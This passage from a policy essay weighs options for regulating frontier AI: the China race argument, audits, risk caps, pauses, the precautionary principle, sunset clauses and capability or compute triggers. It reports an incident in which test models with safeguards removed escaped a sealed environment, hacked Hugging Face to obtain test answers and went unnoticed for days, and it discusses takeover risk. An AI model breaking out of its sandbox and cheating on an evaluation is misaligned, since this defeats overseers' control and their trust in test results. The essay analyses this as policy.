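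Trump's statements in the autumn followed the same pattern. In September he acknowledged a need for some regulation, gave no specifics and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month he and the leaders of AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

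On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets quote his next words differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", as does IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which cites White House pool reports. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", which would mainly mean international rules. In every version he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology.

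Trump's position differs from the evidence-first one, although both lead to fewer rules for now. His main objection is that rules could make the US lose a race, and proof of harm would not address that. His administration does intervene in the industry. Business Standard notes that days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries to obtain a US licence before exporting advanced AI chips to customers there.

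### Would rules hand the lead to China?

One argument for waiting is that if American developers slow down to satisfy a regulator and Chinese developers don't, China will get the most powerful AI first and the world will be no safer. Supporters of a ten-year block on state AI laws made this argument in Congress in 2025. That proposal failed, and a later one would block state laws for three years.

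The China argument deserves a serious answer because it can be right in the very zone where regulation is most needed. In Han and colleagues' model, when the race is short, a national law that binds only one developer lets its rival win. This is true even in the harmful-race zone, where a rule for both would leave both better off. The argument holds only if the winner takes nearly everything, the law causes a real delay, and the rival faces no similar rule.

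In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the argument's premises. Abiri first doubts that any lead will last. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 9.26% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and only 1.70% ahead in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Developers learn from published research and openly released models, staff change jobs, and more efficient methods reduce the need for chips.

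The compute gap between the United States and China remains large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, though this compares only two sites. Yet the best openly released Chinese models are only some months behind the American frontier, so a large advantage in chips has given the United States a fairly short lead.

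*Regulate or Compete?* argued that the American lead over China in AI was large enough to leave time for guardrails, while Abiri argues that it is too fleeting to be worth sacrificing safety for. A three-month test could use up a lead of a few months. But if Chinese developers catch up partly by studying American models, holding back a release slows them too, and a company can keep developing its next model while outsiders test the current one. The best reply to Abiri is that Chinese developers may not keep catching up. If AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI, whoever reaches that point a few months early might pull away.

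China does have such restrictions, though Trump told CBS that it has none. Since August 2023, it has required security assessments and content reviews of generative AI services before they reach the public. The Chinese technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

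Chinese developers are less constrained than this may suggest. Regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft of the 2023 rules, and Abiri quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang calling China's approach "strategically lenient". The rules apply to services offered to the public and mostly concern political content, so a company can build a dangerous model internally without breaking them.

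Baidu's delay also counts against Abiri's claim that well-designed regulation need not slow innovation, because a rule did slow a product. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what documents to supply. Much of the delay may therefore have come from new and unclear procedures. Abiri's other evidence, such as growing investment in European AI, is less relevant, since investment can grow while the most advanced developers lose time.

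Being first may matter less than proponents of the China argument assume. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon of putting it to use. A country that wins the sprint but then has frequent AI accidents could fall behind one that started later and managed the risks better. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper is more about how people deploy AI than how companies develop it. It supports the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want more than it supports compulsory tests before release.

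A rule that bound both the United States and China would remove the objection that only one of them slows down. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He and Trump had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but a channel for talks is much weaker than a binding agreement. Whether Trump said "robust" or "globalist", he was rejecting the kind of rule that would best address his own worry about China.

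## The case for acting before harm is shown

Supporters of early rules can concede that nobody has proved that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. They argue that regulating too strictly is a much easier mistake to undo than regulating too late. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, accepts in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026) that regulators will make mistakes and that some rules will be too strict. But a legislature can repeal a bad rule, whereas nobody may be able to reverse the effects of an AI system that has escaped human control.

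If a single AI failure could be permanent, regulation that waits for one to happen would come too late. For this reason, *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that assessments of AI risk must be forward-looking. Smaller failures give some warning. In 2026, OpenAI researchers switched off many of the safeguards on two models to test how well the models could hack inside a sealed environment. Rogoff recounts that the models found an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test, and that nobody noticed for days.

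Rogoff grants that the test was unusual and did no serious harm. The breach is slight evidence against the claim that the first clear proof of danger will be a disaster, because people learned of a problem without one. But fixing that problem does not show that the next system will be safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

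AI may also improve faster than legislatures can act. In one example from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually every intellectual task in 18 months. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, and the first audits are not due until 2028. A legislature on Illinois's timetable that began work at the first milestone might have no working rule by the second.

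Companies caught in a harmful race can't easily solve the problem themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause its own model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but thinks such a pause is unlikely.

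### Audits

Mandatory audits are the mildest of the main proposals. The three bills before Congress would require outside evaluation of frontier models, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on independent checks. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public good. Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" along these lines when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

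Burnham's proposed guardrails are surprisingly mild for someone who thinks a tipping point is near. They include no pause or cap, and no penalty for a developer that fails the checks. An audit requirement has no natural end, and a developer satisfies it separately for each model.

Some experts doubt that even audits are realistic. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American specialists rated 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But these ratings reflected feasibility as well as desirability, and they date from early 2025, well before the Hugging Face breach and before opinion in Congress shifted.

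### Caps on pace and risk

A cap allows development to continue below a limit. The AI Futures Project tentatively suggests four rules for the United States. It would start with the simplest and move to better but harder ones, choosing either the second or the third. All the figures are examples.

| Rule | What a frontier company must do | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving its models, for instance by using all its computing power to serve customers | One of the other rules is ready |
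| Minimum computing shares | Spend 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research | Regulators measure AI capabilities and adjust the shares |
| Older models only | Use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months ago | Newer models qualify as they age |
| Risk cap | Keep its estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month | The company shows that its next step is safe, or China speeds up |

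The second rule leaves 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. If it used the safety share to improve its models, its rivals would get the benefit of work it had paid for. But if it had to publish too much, the company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The project would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

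The third rule is useful when nobody knows how dangerous the race is, because its effect grows with how much AI is accelerating AI research, which lawmakers can't observe in advance. If the acceleration is rapid, nine-month-old models will be far behind the newest ones and the rule will slow companies a good deal. If it is slight, companies will lose little by using older models. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

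The project thinks a risk cap would be best if the government ran it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the cap by choosing a safer method or by slowing down. But nobody has a reliable way to produce the estimates, and companies would press the assessors for low ones.

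To show how the cap might work, the project assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These figures are judgments in a worked example, as Gan (2026) also points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and nobody has measured either of them.

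The example shows that monthly limits allow more total risk when the period is longer. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 18 months is about 42%, which roughly matches the project's figure. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 0.6% a month. A cap on total risk would avoid this problem, but companies would then have to divide the allowance among themselves.

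The project acknowledges that even 1% a month is an enormous risk, noting that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. It accepts this much risk from AI because it thinks the United States can slow down alone for only about a year before China catches up.

The project's team takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously but disagrees about how soon to strictly cap the pace of development. Everyone on the team would do so once AI fully automates coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them favour trials of milder limits immediately.

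### Pauses and bans

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who violated the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

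The ban is worded very broadly. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That might cover existing models. The pause is also flawed because it ends with an administrative step rather than on a set date. Opponents of AI could prolong it by holding up the agency's budget, even if researchers had solved the safety problems.

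Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one, but that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. That does not guarantee a majority for a pause. Days later, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on advanced models and data centre construction, as Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. But Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat who is helping start a House group on AI safety, told Newsweek that choosing between doing nothing and banning AI is a "false choice".

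*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping the development of superintelligence worldwide until people can build it safely. According to the paper, the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but the political will does not yet exist.

### The precautionary principle

These proposals rely on some version of the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law about acting before the evidence is complete. In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, rules out "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Many people who oppose caps could accept this, since it leaves open which measures are cost-effective.

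The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, says that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". For AI, this would require developers to show that a model is safe before they build or release it.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. He argues that rules carry risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids regulation. If a pause on AI might delay a cancer treatment, the government would have to prove that the pause was safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They tend to notice what a new technology might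 take away more than what they would miss without it.

Sachs defends the strong form of the principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that it makes companies study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt but does not demand zero risk. This approach makes sense where companies hold most of the evidence, as they do with AI, but its effect depends on how much proof the law requires. If nobody can show that safety methods will work on stronger models, a strict burden of proof would in effect halt development of those models.

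Sunstein's alternative is to confine special precautions to catastrophic or irreversible harms. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses a version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who asks us to choose between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, it seems sensible to take the second. Gardiner would avoid the worst case when we have no reliable probabilities, find the possible disaster unacceptable and care little about the gains we give up. The threat must also be credible, so that an imaginary disaster can't justify a rule.

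Advanced AI arguably meets all of these conditions except the one about gains. People care a great deal about cures for diseases, and Sunstein warns against rules that eliminate large benefits or "miracles". Supporters of a pause can answer that it only postpones the benefits. That is a fair defense of a one-year pause, though some patients would die waiting. It does not apply to a permanent ban, which would give up whatever only superintelligence could provide.

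*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option" against irreversible harms, which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent them later. Training auditors and developing ways to verify an AI slowdown would help preserve that ability. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that warns against slowing AI without good reason, also supports some preparation. Such preparation seems the easiest part of the precautionary case to accept, because it costs little if the danger turns out to be small. However, an option is worthless if the government does not use it in time, and officials may still be arguing over whether AI has reached one dangerous milestone after it has passed the next.

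### False alarms and other costs

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a speech in which Sanders said the experts' fears might be misplaced but "I would rather be safe than sorry". Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a one-year pause would cause a million deaths by delaying medical research. If the pause also reduced by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people, it would save 80 million lives on average. It would break even if it reduced that chance by 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000.

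But this arithmetic would justify a pause in response to almost any imagined disaster with a large enough death toll. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the threat is credible, as Gardiner requires, and on how often past warnings about technology proved false. The pause must also make the disaster less likely, which it won't do if companies resume a year later with no better safety methods.

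Early rules might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, complains that technology executives help write the laws that regulate them. The AI Futures Project's proposed rules on how companies divide their computing power could protect the leaders unintentionally, since a new company with few customers could not easily spend 70% of its computing power on serving them. But these limits would apply only to frontier companies, so smaller rivals could catch up while the leaders slowed down. A rule is more likely to entrench the leaders if it also covers companies that are trying to reach the frontier.

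The risk of giving the state too much power is harder to dismiss. Rogoff, who wants more safeguards, also warns that governments could use instability caused by AI to justify extending their authority. A regulator that could stop a company's research based on a risk estimate could use that power to punish a company that had criticised the president. The project's preferred rule, the risk cap, is by the project's own account the easiest to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Computing shares are cruder, but they apply equally to every frontier company, and cheating is easier to see. A country whose citizens distrust their government might reasonably prefer computing shares. Leaving AI unregulated also concentrates power, but in the companies that control it.

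Development could also move abroad, especially to China. The project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but it allows about a year for a pause because a halt would slow Chinese developers too. It would use that year to improve safety and protect models from theft. Companies could speed up again if China was about to overtake them. This plan answers the objection to a short pause, but not the objection to a long pause by a single country.

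An international agreement could delay AI development by years or even decades. During a long halt, however, countries might accumulate large numbers of chips that they were not allowed to use to develop AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could start using all of them at once, and AI might then advance faster than if nobody had paused. To deter countries from breaking an agreement, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

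## The case for provisional rules: expiry dates, reviews and triggers

Lawmakers who can't tell whether a race is harmful could pass a rule now and arrange in advance for it to change. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends this approach, called adaptive regulation, as the default for emerging technologies. Regulators know little about a new technology at first, and it keeps changing after they write the rules. If they plan to revise, they can start with a rough rule and improve it.

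The paper also describes two problems that revision alone can't solve. First, some technologies carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, and nobody can learn from experience about a disaster that happens only once, so the paper recommends working through scenarios beforehand. Second, people react to rules, for instance by finding ways around them, so a regulator should prepare to cope with harm that its rule fails to prevent.

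Without a plan for revising them, rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) explains that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability to revision.

### Preparing to regulate later

In *Radical Optionality*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in April 2026, the institute's Winter and Bullock propose holding off on most restrictions for now and spending heavily on the government's ability to impose them later. They think AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, but say nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be. They argue that a technology with AI's military uses will need some government oversight, and that because a competent regulator takes years to build, a government that starts hiring only once the danger is obvious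 will be too late.

Winter and Bullock's proposals include company reports to the government, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, higher pay for technical staff and better security against theft. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and companies might have little to do. For example, Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. Winter and Bullock would spend "almost unlimited" money on such preparation, and argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could still be worth its price.

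The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests AI models, receives $15 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Its British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much.

Winter and Bullock admit that a government with more power to regulate AI might use it badly. For this reason, they leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing a dispute in which they believe the Department of War misused such powers to punish Anthropic. A bigger gap is that they don't say what would show that it is time to regulate.

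### What happens if nobody acts

A legislature can settle part of that question beforehand by writing a sunset clause, a scheduled review or a trigger into the law. A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review requires someone to examine the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. A trigger is a measurable condition that, when met, turns a rule on or off or moves it to another level.

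Expiry dates, reviews and triggers differ mainly in what happens if the legislature does nothing, which is common. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

| Device | Who must act for the rule to survive | Who gains from inaction | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by renewing it | Opponents of the rule | A useful rule lapses, or a useless one gets renewed without much thought |
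| Scheduled review | Nobody | Supporters of the rule as it stands | The legislature ignores the review |
| Trigger that tightens a rule | Nobody, but someone must establish that the condition has been met before the rule tightens | People who prefer the looser rule | The trigger measures the wrong thing, or the people responsible for measuring it have a reason not to look |

A law can let an official, rather than the legislature, renew a temporary restriction. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the bills before Congress, the commerce secretary could order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first, provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. This seems sensible for a severe restriction, because the government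 would have to justify the order again every three months, but the order wouldn't lapse merely because Congress was busy.

### Expiry dates on rules and on bans on rules

An expiry date can apply to a restriction on AI companies or to a ban on such restrictions. If Congress does nothing, companies become freer when a restriction expires, but can face new rules when a ban on restrictions expires.

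In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It let the ban expire in 2004, and the weapons became legal again under federal law. In 1998 it imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, which it extended repeatedly and made permanent in 2016. Sellers of the weapons and of internet access both got the result they wanted. An expiry date can therefore matter less than who has the power to pass or block a renewal.

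The June 2026 House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had expiry dates of both kinds. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the time limit would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue".

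The draft's transparency duties would also have lapsed after three years. If Congress had done nothing, the federal duties would have ended just as states regained the power to regulate AI development. Developers would have had a reason to bargain over a renewal to avoid the return of differing state laws, and safety groups would have had a reason to bargain to keep the federal rules.

The draft also required independent audits, which built on those in Illinois, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. Congress would therefore have seen about four rounds of audits before the transparency duties lapsed. The auditors would have checked whether each company's safety measures were good enough, which the draft took to mean that a model's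 expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Private auditors would therefore have had to answer much the same question that lawmakers can't answer.

Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's block on state laws a "generational mistake". McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a House Democratic commission on AI also criticised the draft.

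In July Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's other sponsors introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. ARI considers it better than the earlier proposal but says it still needs critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and it was still there in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

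The revised bill's block on state laws has no expiry date. It covers only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks, and states could still protect children and consumers. But if the federal rules on those three subjects proved weak, a state could not add stronger ones unless Congress passed another law. Winter and Bullock warn that a broad block on state laws would be unlikely to be reversed. They would let Congress settle on a federal approach first and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than the ten-year block that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, because it replaces the state rules with federal ones. Keeping the three-year limit would still have been safer, since nobody knows how well the federal rules will work.

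### Do legislatures really look again?

Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that lawmakers should generally prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognised risks. A temporary law gives them a chance to learn before they commit themselves. They lose this advantage if they renew every law without looking at what happened.

American states have tried expiry dates on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by the early 1980s. Under a typical law, a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews it and votes to keep it. Richard Kearney surveyed the states for *Sunset* (1990), an article in Public Administration Review, and found that about a third of the 36 had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few important agencies.

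Texas kept its system and reviews most agencies about every 12 years. Since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 others, but agencies have survived roughly four in five reviews. When the legislature renews an agency, it usually changes the agency's powers or procedures as well. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports that about 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. That figure may make the process look more effective than it is, because ten of the commission's twelve members are legislators, who can avoid recommending what their colleagues would reject. The figure also does not show how many of the changes Texas would have made without a sunset law.

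The record on occupational licences is less encouraging. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), by Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, found eight cases over about 40 years in which a state had stopped requiring a licence for an occupation, although many states had been running sunset reviews for most of that time. This isn't a clean test of sunset clauses, because many licensing rules had no expiry date. But it fits a familiar pattern in which licensed barbers, for example, have a strong reason to defend a rule that keeps competitors out, while their customers hardly notice what it costs them.

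These findings suggest that a sunset clause will often lead to changes in a law's details but only occasionally end the law. AI safety rules might be easier to end. The state agencies had staff and licence holders who would fight to keep them, whereas a safety rule for frontier AI burdens a few very rich companies and benefits the public, few of whom will follow a renewal vote. The rule's auditors would defend it, but they would have much less money than the companies they audit.

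Expiry dates also give legislators leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor had used the renewal bill to press for an unrelated measure on which public toilets transgender people may use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open. Legislators could use an AI safety law that was about to lapse in the same way, and a last-minute renewal would leave little time to consider whether the law was working.

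### Postponed duties and the pace of AI

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems shortly before most of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, moved the start from that date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

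Technical standards that companies needed to comply were running late. The European Commission first proposed a trigger, under which the duties would start some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final amendment uses fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply whether or not the standards are ready. Revision can also tighten a law. The same amendment that loosened these duties added a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of people, which began to apply in December 2026.

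These intervals are long compared with the pace of AI progress. In January 2025 the best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, according to the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced it. Twenty-two months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools such as web search. The EU's postponement for most high-risk systems lasts 16 months, Illinois's first audits will come at least 17 months after the governor signed the law, and the June draft would have given Congress three years before it had to look again. Test scores are a poor guide to danger, but a review based on what models could do three years earlier might miss most of the capabilities that mattered.

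Some organisations can review their rules more often. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies review their controls on AI every three or six months and tighten them automatically if certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. The proposal is untested, and it concerns how agencies manage their own use of AI. A legislature could not rewrite a statute every three months, but it could set the main duties by law and let a regulator update the details, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring an annual review of the minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks.

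More frequent reviews also leave less time for evidence to accumulate. If the first audits take place a year after a law passes, a review at that point can show very little about whether audits work. The June draft would have required CAISI's director to report to Congress each year, starting in January 2028, on safety incidents, audit results and gaps in CAISI's powers. Such reports would let lawmakers see a problem early without having to decide each time whether to keep the law.

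### Triggers and what they measure

A trigger can respond faster than a scheduled review because the legislature has already voted. The Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a column by a law professor at Penn State, proposes passing several sets of AI laws now, each to take effect only if a particular future arrives. For example, large job losses could trigger extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich, and job growth could trigger better sick leave. If politicians disagreed about whether a condition had been met, the courts would decide.

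The column points out that states already have laws of this kind on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. Several states passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and some took effect within days or weeks of the 2022 ruling. Some states' expansions of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, will end if the federal government pays a smaller share of the cost. Both conditions are public events that are hard to dispute. Unemployment figures would work nearly as well as triggers, though they arrive late. It is much harder to say when an AI model has become dangerous, and a court case over that question could last longer than the model stays in use.

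Many AI laws avoid that difficulty by using training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records of the chips used, but it measures what the model can do only indirectly.

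A fixed computing-power threshold becomes a worse stand-in for capability as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in three years with 1/216 of the computing power, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover the new model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold at that level would therefore already miss some of the most advanced models.

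Thresholds based on money also become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model of its day. Winter and Bullock report that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That excludes the cost of earlier experiments, but SB 1047's threshold would still have looked badly out of date within months, and changing it would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the threshold to reassure small companies. They would instead let a regulator define "frontier model" and update the definition, though they accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

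The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, and an official would have to consider raising them every two years. The reason is that as chips get cheaper, more small companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover developers whose models are far behind the frontier. But if a dangerous model needed only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to lower the threshold because the official could not. A better rule would let the threshold move both ways, or would also cover any model that matched the tested capabilities of the models above it.

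Capability triggers also have problems, because deciding whether one has been met can depend on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if the company observes AI substantially speeding up the development of better AI, or expects it to. In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

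By Anthropic's account, a trigger that counted only observed progress would not have gone off yet. Including expectations gives people time to prepare, which is valuable if the acceleration could soon become too fast to manage. But expectations are easy to dispute. Anthropic judged its own case, and a less cautious company with the same data could have said it expected no such speed-up. People can disagree about observed progress too. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before.

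To copy this threshold, lawmakers would have to give outsiders access to the company's data and say who decides when the threshold has been met. They could also let expected acceleration trigger closer monitoring, which does little harm if the forecast is wrong, and let observed acceleration trigger limits on development.

### Investors and lobbyists

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) and related work that legal certainty is not a good enough reason to avoid temporary laws, although businesses often complain that they can't plan around rules that may change. If a law has an expiry date, people at least know when it might change. The EU's rules for high-risk AI had no expiry date. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had known for months that the rules would probably change, but the change became final less than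 a week beforehand.

However, the warning covers only the date, and investors also care about what comes next. Their uncertainty could weaken an audit law while it is still in force. To audit frontier AI companies, a firm would have to hire experts those companies also want, and few firms would make that investment if their market might vanish in three years. The three-year block on state laws would have had a similar weakness for the industry, since a developer planning for 2030 would still have had to consider what California might require.

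Lawmakers can limit the damage by putting expiry dates only on the parts of a law that might do serious harm if they stayed. Reporting duties are the least suitable for expiry, because they cost companies little and produce the evidence lawmakers need to decide about the rest. The June draft did the reverse by making its transparency duties expire.

Repeated lobbying is the more serious objection. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it about sixteen times and made it permanent in 2015. Each deadline gave companies a reason to lobby legislators, who in turn had a reason to keep them waiting. The Financial Times column warns that if lawmakers delay too long, AI will create new billionaires who are ready to capture the regulators. Those billionaires would also be able to lobby before a renewal vote in three years, when they might be even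 richer.

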